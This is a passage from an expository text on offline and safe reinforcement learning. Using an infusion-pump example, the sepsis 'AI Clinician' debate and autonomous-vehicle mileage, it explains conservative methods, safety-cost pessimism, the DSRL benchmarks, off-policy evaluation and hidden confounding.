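If a hospital has never run its infusion pump at the high rate, no algorithm can learn from its records whether that rate is harmless or lethal. Most offline methods therefore keep the new policy to actions the records cover. Some limit how far the policy may move from the behaviour policy, and others lower the estimated value of poorly covered actions so that the policy avoids them. Researchers first developed both approaches to protect reward, and they need some changes to protect people.

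### Limiting the distance from the behaviour policy

Under a distance limit, the algorithm looks for the policy π with the highest estimated value among those with D(π, π_β) ≤ ε. Here π_β is the behaviour policy, D measures how much two policies differ, and people choose ε. A common choice for D is the KL divergence, which for a single decision is the sum over all actions of π(a) × ln(π(a)/π_β(a)).

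In the pump example, the hospital used the low rate for 80% of patients and the medium rate for 20%. A policy that always uses the medium rate has a divergence of ln(1/0.2), or about 1.6. A policy that gives even one patient in a thousand the high rate has an infinite divergence, because π_β is zero for that rate. Any finite ε therefore rules out the high rate. With ε = 0.5, the best allowed policy gives the medium rate to about 66% of patients and the low rate to the others. Its average score is 6.3, compared with 5.4 for the hospital's mixture and 7 for the medium rate alone.

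The divergence depends on how often the staff chose each rate, not on how much evidence there is about it. If the log held 8,000 low and 2,000 medium infusions instead of 100 and 25, the hospital could be almost certain that the medium rate was better, but the same ε would still keep a third of patients on the low rate. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) point out in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that most of these methods also have to estimate the behaviour policy first, which may be especially complex when the data come from several sources, as hospital records do.

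TD3+BC, a 2021 method by Fujimoto and Gu, needs no such estimate. It penalises the squared distance between the policy's action â and the logged action a by minimising (a − â)² − λQ(s, â), where Q is the estimated value of taking â in state s and λ sets how much that value counts. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar loss and shows that its solution is the logged action plus λ/2 times the slope of Q. Suppose a nurse set a pump to 4 millilitres an hour, the estimated value rises by 0.5 for each extra millilitre an hour, and λ is 2. The loss is then lowest at 4.5 millilitres an hour. The penalty keeps the change small, but whether a small change is harmless depends on the drug.

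Implicit Q-learning avoids unlogged actions during value estimation. It replaces the maximum over all actions in the next state with a value V, fitted to the logged actions using a lopsided loss that gives more weight to actions better than V than to worse ones. With equal weights, V for the pump is the plain average, 5.4. If better actions get nine times the weight of worse ones, V rises to 6.4, and with 99 times the weight, it rises to 6.9. V approaches 7, the value of the best logged action, and the calculation never uses the estimate of 8 for the high rate.

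### Subtracting a penalty for thin data

The other remedy, pessimism, subtracts a penalty from each action's estimated value, and the penalty is larger when there is less data on that action. In the pump example, the penalty could be the standard error, which is 10/√n after n infusions. This gives 5 − 1 = 4 for the low rate and 7 − 2 = 5 for the medium rate. For the high rate, n is zero, so the penalty is infinite and the rate is ruled out. The medium rate scores highest, and it is the right choice.

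The medium rate scores highest because the penalty is modest. With a penalty of two standard errors, both logged rates would score 3, and with any larger penalty the low rate would score higher.

Suppose a pessimistic algorithm subtracts from each action's estimated value a penalty b(a) at least as large as the error in that estimate. The penalised estimate is then never higher than the action's true value, and never more than 2b(a) below it. Because the algorithm picks the action with the highest penalised estimate, its choice is at most 2b(a) worse than any alternative a. For a sequence of decisions, the shortfall against a comparison policy is at most twice the total penalty that the comparison policy would accumulate.

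The bound contains only the penalties of the comparison policy, so the data need to cover just what a good policy would do. Theorists measure this coverage with a concentrability coefficient, the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, of how often the comparison policy produces a pair to how often the data contain it. The coefficient is 1/0.2 = 5 for "always medium", 1.25 for "always low" and infinite for "always high", so there is no guarantee of doing as well as the high rate if that rate happens to be excellent. In *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2025) cite 2021 work by Rashidinejad and others for these coefficients. They note that the coefficients don't depend on the reward function and that, with good coverage, the error typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

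This assumption is weaker than full coverage, but nobody can check it from the log alone, because checking it requires knowing what a good policy would do. The guarantee also fails if the penalty is smaller than the real error. That can happen when a neural network makes the estimates, because a motor command that never repeats exactly has no simple count n.

### Conservative Q-learning

Kumar and colleagues designed conservative Q-learning (CQL) to be pessimistic without counting anything. Their most widely applicable version trains the value network to minimise

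α × E_s[ ln Σ_a exp Q(s, a) − E_{a∼π_β} Q(s, a) ] + ½ × E_{s,a,s′}[ (Q(s, a) − target)² ]

where E denotes an average over the log. The terms do the following:

- **ln Σ_a exp Q(s, a)** is a smooth version of the maximum over all actions, logged or not. For the pump's starting estimates of 5, 7 and 8, it is about 8.3. Minimising it lowers whichever estimates are highest.
- **E_{a∼π_β} Q(s, a)** is the average estimate for the actions the staff took, 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 7 = 5.4. It has a minus sign, so minimising the whole expression raises these estimates.
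- **The squared error** is the usual Q-learning term, which pulls each logged pair towards its target.
- **α** sets how much the first two terms count compared with the third.

In the first update, the downward pressure on each rate's estimate is the rate's share of the soft maximum minus its share of the log. This is 0.71 − 0 = 0.71 for the high rate, 0.26 − 0.20 = 0.06 for the medium rate and 0.04 − 0.80 = −0.76 for the low rate. The high rate's estimate therefore falls quickly, the medium rate's falls slightly and the low rate's rises. The squared error then pulls the estimates for the low and medium rates back towards their recorded averages. The high rate has no records, so the squared error doesn't affect its estimate, which keeps falling.

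If each rate has its own entry in a table and training runs until the logged values settle, α = 1 gives 5.44 for the medium rate and 5.39 for the low rate. With α = 2, the medium rate gets 5.06 and the low rate 5.49, so the policy returns to the hospital's usual choice. The switch happens at about α = 1.07. A log with the same proportions but eighty times as many infusions would give exactly the same values, so engineers should lower α as their data grow. In Kumar and colleagues' theory, the required α also shrinks with more data.

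They proved that, if α is large enough, the policy's estimated value is no higher than its true value, with high probability. For simplicity, their analysis assumes that every action has some chance of appearing in the log in every logged state. The pump's high rate breaks that assumption, so CQL's treatment of it depends on the downward pressure just described and, in a neural network, on how strongly the estimates for similar actions keep each other from falling.

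In a second theorem, Kumar and colleagues prove that the new policy's true return is, with high probability, at least that of the behaviour policy minus a margin that shrinks with more data. They call this "safe policy improvement", but "safe" refers only to average return. A policy that relieved most patients' pain slightly better but killed one in ten thousand could satisfy the theorem.

They also showed that, in theory, one form of CQL acts as a distance limit. It maximises the return in the logged data minus a penalty for differing from the behaviour policy. Up to a constant factor, that penalty is 4 for "always medium" and 0.25 for "always low".

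CQL's advantage was greatest on mixed data. When the log combined random and expert control of Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, CQL scored 110.5 on a scale where 100 is roughly expert level, and the best of the other methods scored 11.1. On purely expert data, behaviour cloning did almost as well as CQL (109.0 against 109.9). Kumar and colleagues also compared predicted with actual returns on three tasks. CQL underestimated returns on all three, as intended, while the other methods tended to overestimate them.

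Even with pessimism about actions, the value updates use only states from the log, while the finished policy can drift into states that nobody recorded, as a cloned policy can. Kumar and colleagues mention this risk for policies in use, and neither of their guarantees removes the need for enough data about each state the policy reaches.

### For safety costs, pessimism points the other way

Suppose the hospital also records serious harm separately from the score, and has seen none at either logged infusion rate. The best estimate of the harm rate is then zero for both, but it is based on 100 infusions at the low rate and only 25 at the medium rate. The earlier bound for a record without failures gives the highest harm rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence.

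| Rate | Times in the log | Estimated value | Value after penalty | Highest plausible harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 100 | 5 | 4 | 3% |
| Medium | 25 | 7 | 5 | 11% |
| High | 0 | 8 | none | 100% |

If the hospital accepts a harm rate of up to 5%, only the low rate qualifies. A policy that was pessimistic about reward alone would choose the medium rate. (A real hospital would want a far lower limit, and then neither rate would qualify on 125 infusions.)

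Where data are thin, a pessimistic method has to lower its estimates of reward and raise its estimates of cost. If a programmer reused the reward code for costs, the code would lower the estimated harm wherever data were scarce, and the high rate would look like the safest of the three.

Keswani and colleagues train two networks to estimate reward and two to estimate danger, then use the smaller reward estimate and the larger danger estimate. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, also train two networks for each, but their printed training equations use the smaller estimate for both. This guards against overestimating reward but makes underestimating danger more likely. Their policies still did well in tests, perhaps because they also imitate the logged actions closely.

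### Offline learning under a safety limit

Offline safe reinforcement learning combines the two kinds of restriction. The goal is to maximise expected reward J_r(π) while keeping the expected safety cost J_c(π) at or below d and the distance from the data D(π, π_β) at or below ε. These restrictions can conflict. Hu and colleagues note that staying close to the data makes a policy less safe if the data contain unsafe behaviour, but removing the unsafe records may also remove the highest rewards.

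A limit on J_c limits only an average. If a quarter of the patients are older, and a policy harms 20% of them but no younger patients, the average is 5% and the policy meets a limit of 5%. A stricter approach sets the limit at every state. A state is feasible if some policy could start there and never break the constraint. A car five metres from a wall and heading for it at 100 kilometres an hour is already in an infeasible state, even though it has not hit anything yet.

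To find feasible states from a log, the algorithm gives each state a number h, for example −1 if it is safe and 25 if it violates the constraint. It then estimates each action's danger, which is the worst h after that action if all later choices are the best possible. Ignoring discounting, the danger of an action is the larger of the current h and the danger of the next state, and the danger of a state is that of its least dangerous action. A recorded crash has h = 25, so the state just before it, where braking no longer helps, also gets 25. One step earlier, the car can still avoid the crash by braking, so accelerating gets 25, braking gets −1, and the state is feasible.

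The main methods handle the limit in different ways:

- **Imitating safe behaviour.** BC-Safe clones only those recorded episodes that stayed within the limit.
- **Adjustable fines.** Lagrangian methods raise a fine λ on each unit of cost until the policy meets the limit, as in the self-driving example. An agent that is still acting can count its violations to set λ, but an offline algorithm has to estimate them. Chemingui and colleagues' method, O3SRL, avoids a separate estimation step. It switches between five fixed fines and gradually favours the one under which the current policy does worst, which is a high fine if the policy costs too much and a low one if it has room to spare.
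- **Pessimistic costs.** CPQ treats unlogged actions as dangerous and learns reward values only from safe transitions.
- **Prediction on request.** The Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT) learns to predict the logged action from the recent history plus the reward and cost that followed. In use, the operator asks for high reward and low cost. Hu and colleagues' QPT adds value estimates to this, and uses them to discard proposed actions that seem too costly.
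- **Feasibility.** FISOR and Keswani and colleagues' FOCAL maximise reward in states they estimate to be feasible and minimise danger in the others.

### How often policies exceed their limits

Researchers usually compare these methods on DSRL, a benchmark that Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*. In its 38 simulated tasks, robots navigate around hazards, run under a speed limit or circle inside a boundary, and cars drive through traffic. To create the logs, Liu and colleagues trained many agents by trial and error under different cost limits, recorded their episodes and thinned out near-duplicates. The remaining episodes, more than 75,000, range from cautious, low-reward behaviour to reckless, high-reward behaviour. A policy counts as safe if its average cost divided by the limit is at most 1.

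Liu and colleagues found that cloning all the data broke the cost limits, while cloning only the safe episodes mostly kept to them but earned less reward. Methods based on Q-learning were sometimes very unsafe and sometimes far too cautious. On one task with a simulated car robot, CPQ's average cost was 12.5 times the limit. In the driving tasks, its cost was nearly zero, but it made almost no progress and its reward was slightly below the benchmark's minimum. Liu and colleagues attribute this to errors in estimated cost. A modest error in a reward estimate rarely changes which policy looks best. Near a limit, however, underestimating the cost removes the penalty, and overestimating it makes the policy too cautious.

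They also tested the effect of wrong records by relabelling some high-cost episodes as low-cost ones with extra reward, much as a hospital might fail to record a complication. Several methods, including CPQ, performed drastically worse.

Later papers report better results, though mostly for their own methods. Chemingui and colleagues tested eight tasks with a strict limit of 5, Keswani and colleagues 26 tasks with limits of 5 or 10, and Hu and colleagues all 38 with a limit of 10. Counting the tasks on which each method's average cost exceeded the limit gives:

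| Method | 8 tasks (2025) | 26 tasks (2026) | 38 tasks (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC-Safe | 7 | not tested | 1 |
| CDT | 6 | 16 | 15 |
| CPQ | 3 | 14 | 11 |
| FISOR | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| The paper's own method | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each team's own method has a perfect record, and the only other method that does is FISOR, in one paper. This evidence is weaker than it looks because Hu and colleagues reported the best configuration of every method according to its test scores. They could do that because they had a simulator to test in, which someone with only a log would not have.

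Results for the same method also vary a lot between papers. On DroneRun, FISOR's average cost before dividing by the limit was about 12.6 in Chemingui and colleagues' tests, 2.8 in Keswani and colleagues' and 1.6 in Hu and colleagues'. The different limits can't easily explain this, because FISOR tries to minimise cost whatever the limit. Each figure comes from only three training runs, with 20 test episodes per run.

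With a cost limit of 10 and a cost of one per violation, a policy also counts as safe on this benchmark if it violates the constraint ten times in an average episode. Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark measures only average cost, even for methods like theirs that aim for safety in every state. If a policy completed sixty test episodes without a violation, its true violation rate could still plausibly be 5% per episode. The results are useful for comparing algorithms but provide very little evidence about the risk of catastrophes.

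### Logs without failures

DSRL has many recorded violations because simulated agents were free to cause them, but real logs from dangerous work often have few or none. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of robot operators who stop a recording whenever the robot is about to hit something. The last recorded state looks safe, although the robot's momentum would have carried it into the obstacle.

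Methods that estimate feasibility fail on such a log because, if no state in the data has h = 25, there is nothing to pass back and every state looks feasible. Xue and colleagues showed this by removing all unsafe data from 17 DSRL tasks. They counted a policy as safe if its average cost was at most 10. FISOR was not safe on any of the tasks, and its average cost was nearly 11 times the threshold. Plain cloning was not safe on any task either, even though it copied only safe behaviour, and its average cost was 4.4 times the threshold.

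Xue and colleagues propose to generate the missing costs from a written description of the constraint. Their method, PROCO, works as follows:

1. A language model receives a description of the task and of what counts as unsafe. It writes a cost function, a short program that labels states as safe or unsafe, with instructions to be stricter than the description.
2. PROCO checks the program against 100 real unsafe samples, all of which it must catch, and against the safe data, of which it should flag only a certain share. If the program fails, the language model gets feedback and tries again.
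3. Separately, PROCO trains several networks on the safe data to predict the next state from the current state and action.
4. Starting from logged states, the policy acts for a few steps inside these predictions, with some random noise. PROCO keeps the imagined episodes that end in a violation.
5. The algorithm learns feasibility from the real and imagined episodes together, but learns reward from the real ones only.

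With PROCO added, FISOR was safe on 15 of the 17 tasks. Another method went from two safe tasks to eight, and a third from one to twelve. Safety dropped when Xue and colleagues left out the predicted episodes, the instruction to be strict or the check against real data. Safety also depended on which language model wrote the program.

The safer policies earned less reward, with FISOR's average falling from 0.50 to 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1. That comparison is somewhat unfair, since the 0.50 came from reckless policies. Keswani and colleagues' tests provide a better one. In those tests, FISOR learned from logs that included violations and stayed within the same threshold, scoring 0.49 on the navigation task CarGoal1 and 0.89 on AntVelocity. FISOR with PROCO scored 0.13 and 0.52 on the same tasks when it learned from failure-free logs. The two papers' set-ups differ, so the comparison is rough,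 but recorded failures do seem to increase reward a lot.

PROCO is consistent with the argument that a log alone can't show whether an untried action is harmless or lethal, because it adds information from outside the log. A person has to describe what is unsafe, and the prediction networks have to extrapolate correctly from safe states to unsafe ones. Both are fairly easy in these tasks, because the rule concerns something like distance or speed, and a robot moves in much the same way two centimetres from a hazard as ten centimetres away.

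The pump is a harder case. "The patient must keep breathing" describes the constraint accurately but doesn't give the infusion rate at which breathing stops. Networks trained on low and medium infusions would probably predict that breathing slows only a little further at the high rate, since no patient in the log crossed the threshold. PROCO would then generate no violations, and the agent would again learn something false about danger (premise 3). The rule "Never exceed the medium rate" would prevent the deaths, but whoever writes it must already know that the high rate is dangerous.

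The experiment was also easier than learning from a real failure-free log in two ways. PROCO used 100 unsafe samples per task to check the cost function, which would be unacceptable if each one meant a patient had died. The remaining data came from agents that often broke the rules, so they probably contain more close calls than data from careful operators would.

### Does pessimism forbid useful improvement?

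An algorithm that avoids everything unfamiliar may only be able to copy what people already do, and there is some evidence for this. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained CQL on mixtures of random and expert data for two simulated robots and found that its scores fell as the share of random data grew. This is to be expected from a method that penalises distance from the behaviour policy, since that policy is mostly random in such a log. Among the safety methods, CPQ barely moved in the driving tasks, and Hu and colleagues' own policy met the limit on one car task but earned a reward below the lowest on the benchmark's scale.

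Pessimism still leaves room for improvement. In the pump example, a pessimistic policy can raise the average score from the hospital's 5.4 to 7 by giving every patient a rate that only a fifth of them used to receive. Longer tasks leave more room, because a policy can join parts of different records. Kumar and colleagues tested this with a simulated four-legged robot in a maze, where no single recorded route was good enough. On the two medium mazes, behaviour cloning scored 0 and CQL scored 61 and 54. On the large mazes CQL scored only about 15, so joining records gets harder as the routes get longer.

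Some of the lost reward is also due to the particular algorithm rather than to caution itself. In Keswani and colleagues' Safety-Gymnasium tests, FOCAL and FISOR had the same average cost, 0.39 of the limit, but FOCAL's reward was 0.47 and FISOR's was 0.33. Both were trained on the same logs and estimated feasibility in the same way, but they differed mainly in how they turned those estimates into a policy.

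The remaining drawback is that pessimism can reject safe options for lack of evidence. If it relies only on counts, it rejects a rate halfway between low and medium, though a pharmacologist would have good reason to allow it. Under a 5% harm limit, it also rejects the medium rate, which may well be harmless. For a product recommendation or a game, these losses would usually be too great to accept. They are easier to justify when a decision can kill, because wrongly accepting the high rate takes a life, which is far worse than the one point of pain relief each patient loses if that rate is wrongly rejected.

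The hospital can also reduce these losses while keeping the limit. If its doctors keep using the medium rate as they do now, 34 more infusions without harm would bring the total to 59 and lower the highest plausible harm rate to 5%. The algorithm could then choose the medium rate. More routine records would never allow it to choose the high rate, because the doctors don't use that rate.

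## Estimating a policy's risk before it acts

A hospital that has trained an infusion policy on its records still has to decide whether to use it. Testing the policy on some patients would answer this directly, but it would expose them to the risk that offline training avoids. For the first real trial to be safe, the hospital has to estimate the policy's risk from records beforehand.

Off-policy evaluation estimates how a new policy would perform from data that another policy produced. The value estimates from training are a poor guide to that performance, because training selects the policy with the highest estimate and so favours policies that it has overestimated. After n independent trials without a failure, a failure rate of about 3/n is still plausible, but this zero-failure bound doesn't apply directly here because the records are trials of what the staff did, and the new policy would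 act differently.

### Reweighting the log

The most direct method, importance sampling, gives a logged episode more weight if the new policy would have been more likely to produce it. For an episode of T steps, the weight is

w = [π(a₁|s₁) / π_β(a₁|s₁)] × … × [π(a_T|s_T) / π_β(a_T|s_T)]

where π is the new policy and π_β is the behaviour policy. The estimated value of π is (1/n) × Σ wᵢGᵢ, where Gᵢ is the total reward in episode i. Using the safety cost instead of the reward gives an estimate of harm. The method needs no model of how patients respond, because a patient's response to a given dose is equally likely whoever chose the dose, and so it cancels out of the ratio.

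In the pump example, 100 patients received the low rate and scored 5 on average, while 25 received the medium rate and scored 7. To evaluate "always medium", the low-rate patients get a weight of 0 and the medium-rate patients get 1/0.2 = 5. The estimate is (25 × 5 × 7)/125 = 7, which is correct.

Importance sampling works only if the behaviour policy sometimes takes every action that the new policy would take. Suppose a new policy gives half the patients the medium rate and half the lethal high rate. Each medium-rate patient in the log then gets a weight of 2.5, but no patient in the log received the high rate. The estimated value is 3.5 and the estimated harm rate is zero, although the policy's true value is −46.5.

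Even with full coverage, a few episodes may account for most of the total weight. A common measure of this is the effective sample size, which is n divided by the average squared weight. For "always medium", the average squared weight is 0.2 × 5² = 5, so the effective sample size is 125/5 = 25, the number of patients who received that rate.

In longer episodes, the ratios from each step multiply. Suppose the staff set the pump every hour, and a new policy chooses the medium rate 33% of the time instead of the staff's 20%. The squared ratio then averages about 1.1 per step. If the steps are independent, the squared weight of a 100-step episode averages 1.1^100, or about 13,800. A million logged episodes would then be about as informative as 70 episodes run under the new policy. With 200 steps, they would be less informative than one. Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020) write in *What are the Statistical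 Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* that importance sampling has this exponential growth in variance whenever the two policies differ significantly.

A popular variant, weighted importance sampling, divides by the sum of the weights instead of by n. This makes the estimate more stable but slightly biased. If three episodes carry nearly all the weight, the estimate still depends almost entirely on what happened to those three patients.

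### Fitted values, corrections and bounds

Another approach is to fit a value function to the log, much as Q-learning does, but for the new policy instead of the best one. The target for each logged step is the reward plus the discounted value of the new policy's next action. This avoids multiplying ratios, so the estimates vary less. The method assumes that the fitted function can represent the true values and that it extrapolates correctly where the new policy goes outside the logged data. The second assumption fails for the high rate, where a fitted function may again return an 8.

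A doubly robust estimate starts with the fitted values and uses importance weights to correct them. For a single decision, the correction is the average of w × (r − Q̂), where r is the recorded score and Q̂ is the fitted one. If the fitted value for the medium rate is 6, the correction is (25 × 5 × (7 − 6))/125 = 1, which gives the correct estimate of 7. If the fitted value is already right, the errors r − Q̂ average zero, so mistaken weights do no harm. The estimate is therefore sound if either the weights or the fitted values are correct, but not if both are wrong. It can also be unstable when episodes are long, because the weights can be.

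For safety, a bound is more useful than an average. High-confidence off-policy evaluation gives a lower limit on a policy's value that holds with a chosen probability, usually 95%, and the same methods can give an upper limit on harm. One version uses Hoeffding's inequality, which assumes only that the episodes are independent and that the weighted outcomes stay within a known range. For "always medium", each patient's weighted harm lies between 0 and 5. With 125 patients and no recorded harm, the upper limit is 5 × √(ln 20/250), or about 55%. Calculating the limit directly from the 25 medium-rate patients gives 11%. The Hoeffding limit is valid but doesn't use all the information in the data, and it gets much looser as the largest possible weight grows.

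Bootstrapping gives tighter limits. The analyst draws many new datasets from the log, with replacement, and repeats the estimate on each one to see how much it varies. This assumes that the logged patients resemble future ones and that the log contains enough of the outcomes that matter. If no logged patient died, none of the new datasets contains a death, so every estimate of the death rate is zero, with no margin of error. Bootstrapping is therefore useless for catastrophic outcomes that are missing from the log.

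### Ten billion samples for ten decisions

Wang and colleagues proved that fitted values can be unreliable even when the features are good and the dataset is broad. They assumed that the true value of every policy is a weighted sum of d known features of the state and action, so the fitted function has exactly the right form. They also assumed that the data cover all d features as evenly as possible.

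Under these assumptions, ordinary linear regression is accurate for a single decision with a modest number of samples. But for H decisions in a row, there are environments where any algorithm needs on the order of (d/2)^H samples to estimate a policy's value even roughly, where d is the number of features. With 20 features and 10 decisions, that is ten billion samples.

This happens because errors can grow as the algorithm works backwards from the last decision to the first. Each regression target includes an estimate of what follows, and the regression may enlarge that estimate's error if the new policy reaches situations that differ from the logged ones. With 20 features, the amount of data required grows tenfold per step, as if each step multiplied the error by √10, or about 3.2. At that rate, an error of 0.001 at the last step would reach 1 six steps earlier.

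The result concerns the worst case, and many real problems are easier. But the difficult environments have only two actions and a number of states proportional to d × H, so they are not unusually large. Wang and colleagues identify two ways to avoid the difficulty. The data can come from a policy close to the one being evaluated, or the features can satisfy a much stronger condition, such as every value update producing another weighted sum of the same features. Staying close to the data limits the hospital to modest changes, and the condition on the features is hard to verify.

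### A doctor's unrecorded reasons

All of these methods also assume that the record contains everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. An unrecorded influence of this kind is called a hidden confounder. For example, a doctor might notice that a patient's skin looks mottled and treat that patient more aggressively without recording why.

Suppose 2,000 patients have identical records, but half look stable to the doctor at the bedside and half look very ill. Aggressive treatment lowers the death rate from 10% to 5% in those who look stable and from 50% to 40% in those who look very ill. The doctor gives it to 100 of the patients who look stable and 900 of those who look very ill.

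| | Deaths with gentle treatment | Deaths with aggressive treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Looks stable | 90 of 900 | 5 of 100 |
| Looks very ill | 50 of 100 | 360 of 900 |
| All patients, as logged | 140 of 1,000 | 365 of 1,000 |

The log contains only the bottom row, which makes aggressive treatment look more than twice as deadly as gentle treatment, although aggressive treatment saves lives in both groups. An importance-sampling estimate for "always gentle" predicts that the death rate will fall from 25% to 14%, but it would rise to 30% if the hospital adopted that policy.

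More records would only narrow the margin of error around the wrong answer. Being pessimistic about treatments with few records doesn't help, because both treatments have 1,000. A doubly robust estimate doesn't help either, because both of its parts are wrong. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues, 2021) discusses a learned policy that advised less aggressive treatment for severe sepsis, as this kind of error would lead a policy to do.

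Shao develops a remedy based on instrumental variables. An instrument changes the action and affects the outcome only through that action. Fuel prices, for example, change the price of an airline ticket without changing how many people want to travel. In a hospital, the instrument might be which of two equally skilled doctors is on duty, if one tends to treat more aggressively. Shao acknowledges that such methods often need strong assumptions that real data may not satisfy. For example, the estimate would be wrong if the more aggressive doctor also worked the understaffed night shift, because understaffing can itself affect how patients fare.

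### The AI Clinician

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection in which organs start to fail. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels. They disagree about how much of each to give and when, so hospital records contain a wide range of choices for an algorithm to learn from.

In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues trained a policy on hospital records. Their data came from 17,083 intensive-care admissions at a Boston hospital, and they tested the policy on another 79,073 admissions from elsewhere in the United States. They summarised each patient's condition every four hours using 48 variables, and sorted these summaries into 750 states. Five dose levels for each of two treatments gave 25 possible actions. The reward was 100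 if the patient survived for 90 days and −100 if the patient died. They excluded transitions that appeared fewer than five times, a simple way to keep the policy close to the data.

Komorowski and colleagues built 500 versions of the AI policy, scored each by weighted importance sampling on patients held back from training, and kept the version with the highest 95% lower bound. Picking the highest of 500 bounds favours versions that scored well by chance, so the test on other hospitals' records was important. In that test, the median estimated value was 84.5 for the AI policy and 56.9 for the doctors. Ignoring the discount on later outcomes, these values imply death rates of about 8% and 22%. The conversion is rough, since the recorded hospital death rate was 16.4% rather than 22%, but such an improvement would be extraordinary. Komorowski and colleagues themselves reported that all attempts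 over the previous 10 to 15 years to reduce sepsis deaths with new treatments had failed.

The researchers described the value of the policy's treatments as "on average reliably higher than human clinicians". They also reported that deaths were lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the recommended ones. The policy recommended less fluid than the doctors gave, and recommended vasopressors 30% of the time, compared with the doctors' 17%. The university announced the work under the headline *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*.

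Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019), in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, used sepsis to explain what can go wrong in reinforcement learning from patient records. Komorowski and two of his co-authors on the AI Clinician also worked on the guidelines, so this was partly self-criticism. They warn that severely ill patients may receive fluids earlier and still do worse, so an algorithm may wrongly associate early fluids with death. They also report that for one sepsis policy, a cohort of 3,855 patients had an effective sample size of only a few dozen. They conclude that learning from records will be most reliable for refining existing practice and less so for discovering new treatments.

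The sample-size problem could be severe for the AI Clinician, judging by its own figures. Doctors gave roughly the recommended amount of fluid about 36% of the time. If agreement at each step were independent, the chance of agreeing for 14 steps, the average length of a patient's record in Boston, would be 0.36^14, or less than one in a million. But agreement probably clusters in certain patients, such as those who are stable and need little treatment, so the estimate would depend heavily on them.

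Jeter, Josef and colleagues found in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019) that a policy of giving no drugs scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 versions. They argued that importance sampling gives almost no weight to patients for whom the new policy differs from the doctor. The doctors' score therefore includes the deaths of patients nobody could have saved, while the AI policy's score can largely exclude those deaths if the policy differs from the doctors in difficult cases.

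Jeter and colleagues also objected that blood pressure can collapse and recover within a single four-hour step, so the record may show a vasopressor given to someone with normal pressure, and the algorithm may learn to copy this. They noted that patients who received much less fluid than recommended died more often in the Boston data, but not in the other hospitals' data. They also built their own version of the algorithm from the records of 5,366 Boston patients. In the example they showed, it recommended no treatment during hours of dangerously low blood pressure.

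Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that their system was a proof of concept and "nowhere near ready" to direct treatment. They pointed out, fairly it seems, that Jeter and colleagues had used a different model on a small, unusually sick group, so one odd recommendation from it proved little about the original. They also said that the AI policy recommended actions that doctors took fairly often. In 513 of the 750 states, doctors had taken the recommended action more than 5% of the time. In the other 237, they had taken it 5% of the time or less. Even at 5%, the importance ratio is nearly 20, so a patient whose treatment matches the policy at two such steps in a row gets a weight of nearly 400.

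They replied that weighted importance sampling scores the no-drug policy only on the healthiest patients, because it discards anyone who received a drug. They argued that the same bias could not explain the AI policy's high score, since that policy recommends more vasopressors than doctors gave. This is a good answer to the charge that the AI Clinician scored well by withholding drugs. It doesn't rule out a milder version of the bias, because the AI policy's score also comes mainly from patients whose doctors happened to agree with it, and those patients may have been healthier in ways that nobody recorded. They also conceded that the estimator can rank withholding all drugs above what real doctors did for reasons unrelated to the quality of the treatment.

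Komorowski and colleagues also used their model to simulate 2.5 million patient histories, and it predicted a death rate of 22.47%, close to the recorded 22.5%. But the simulated patients received the doctors' treatments, so the match supports the model's predictions for existing care and provides little evidence about what would happen under the AI policy.

Komorowski and colleagues wrote in 2018, and again in their reply, that the system needed prospective testing, meaning tests on new patients as they arrive. Such testing can begin with the policy making recommendations that nobody follows. Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP1* (2022) is the protocol for a passive evaluation of this kind. MedPath's registry entry *AI Clinician XP2 Pilot Study* describes a planned follow-up in which senior intensive-care doctors would see the recommendations. They would be asked whether the suggested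 dose seemed appropriate and whether they would step in if a machine were about to give it automatically. Such studies can expose alarming advice at little risk, but they can't measure whether the advice saves lives, because patients still receive the treatment their doctors choose.

The follow-up was due to finish in June 2023, but its record, *AI Clinician XP2* (2023), lists its status as unknown and has not been updated since February 2023. No published trial appears to have tested whether following the AI Clinician's advice changes survival. Newer work has also been mostly retrospective. In *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* (August 2026), Zhang, Liang and colleagues trained a steroid treatment policy on one set of hospital records and tested it on another.

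Trials so far give no clear support for the general strategy of restricting fluids. The largest randomised trial of it in early septic shock was stopped for futility and found no reduction in deaths. The review *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* concludes that recent trials favour neither generous nor restrictive early fluids. These findings don't refute the AI Clinician, because it adjusts doses to each patient, but they give no reason to expect an improvement as large as the one estimated for it.

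### How many miles prove a car safe?

Sepsis deaths are common enough for a log to contain thousands of them, but fatal car crashes are much rarer per mile driven. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate that they are as safe as human drivers. The death rate for human drivers in the United States was 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the zero-failure bound, self-driving cars would have to travel 3/(1.09 × 10^−8), or about 275 million, miles without a death to match that rate with 95% confidence. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

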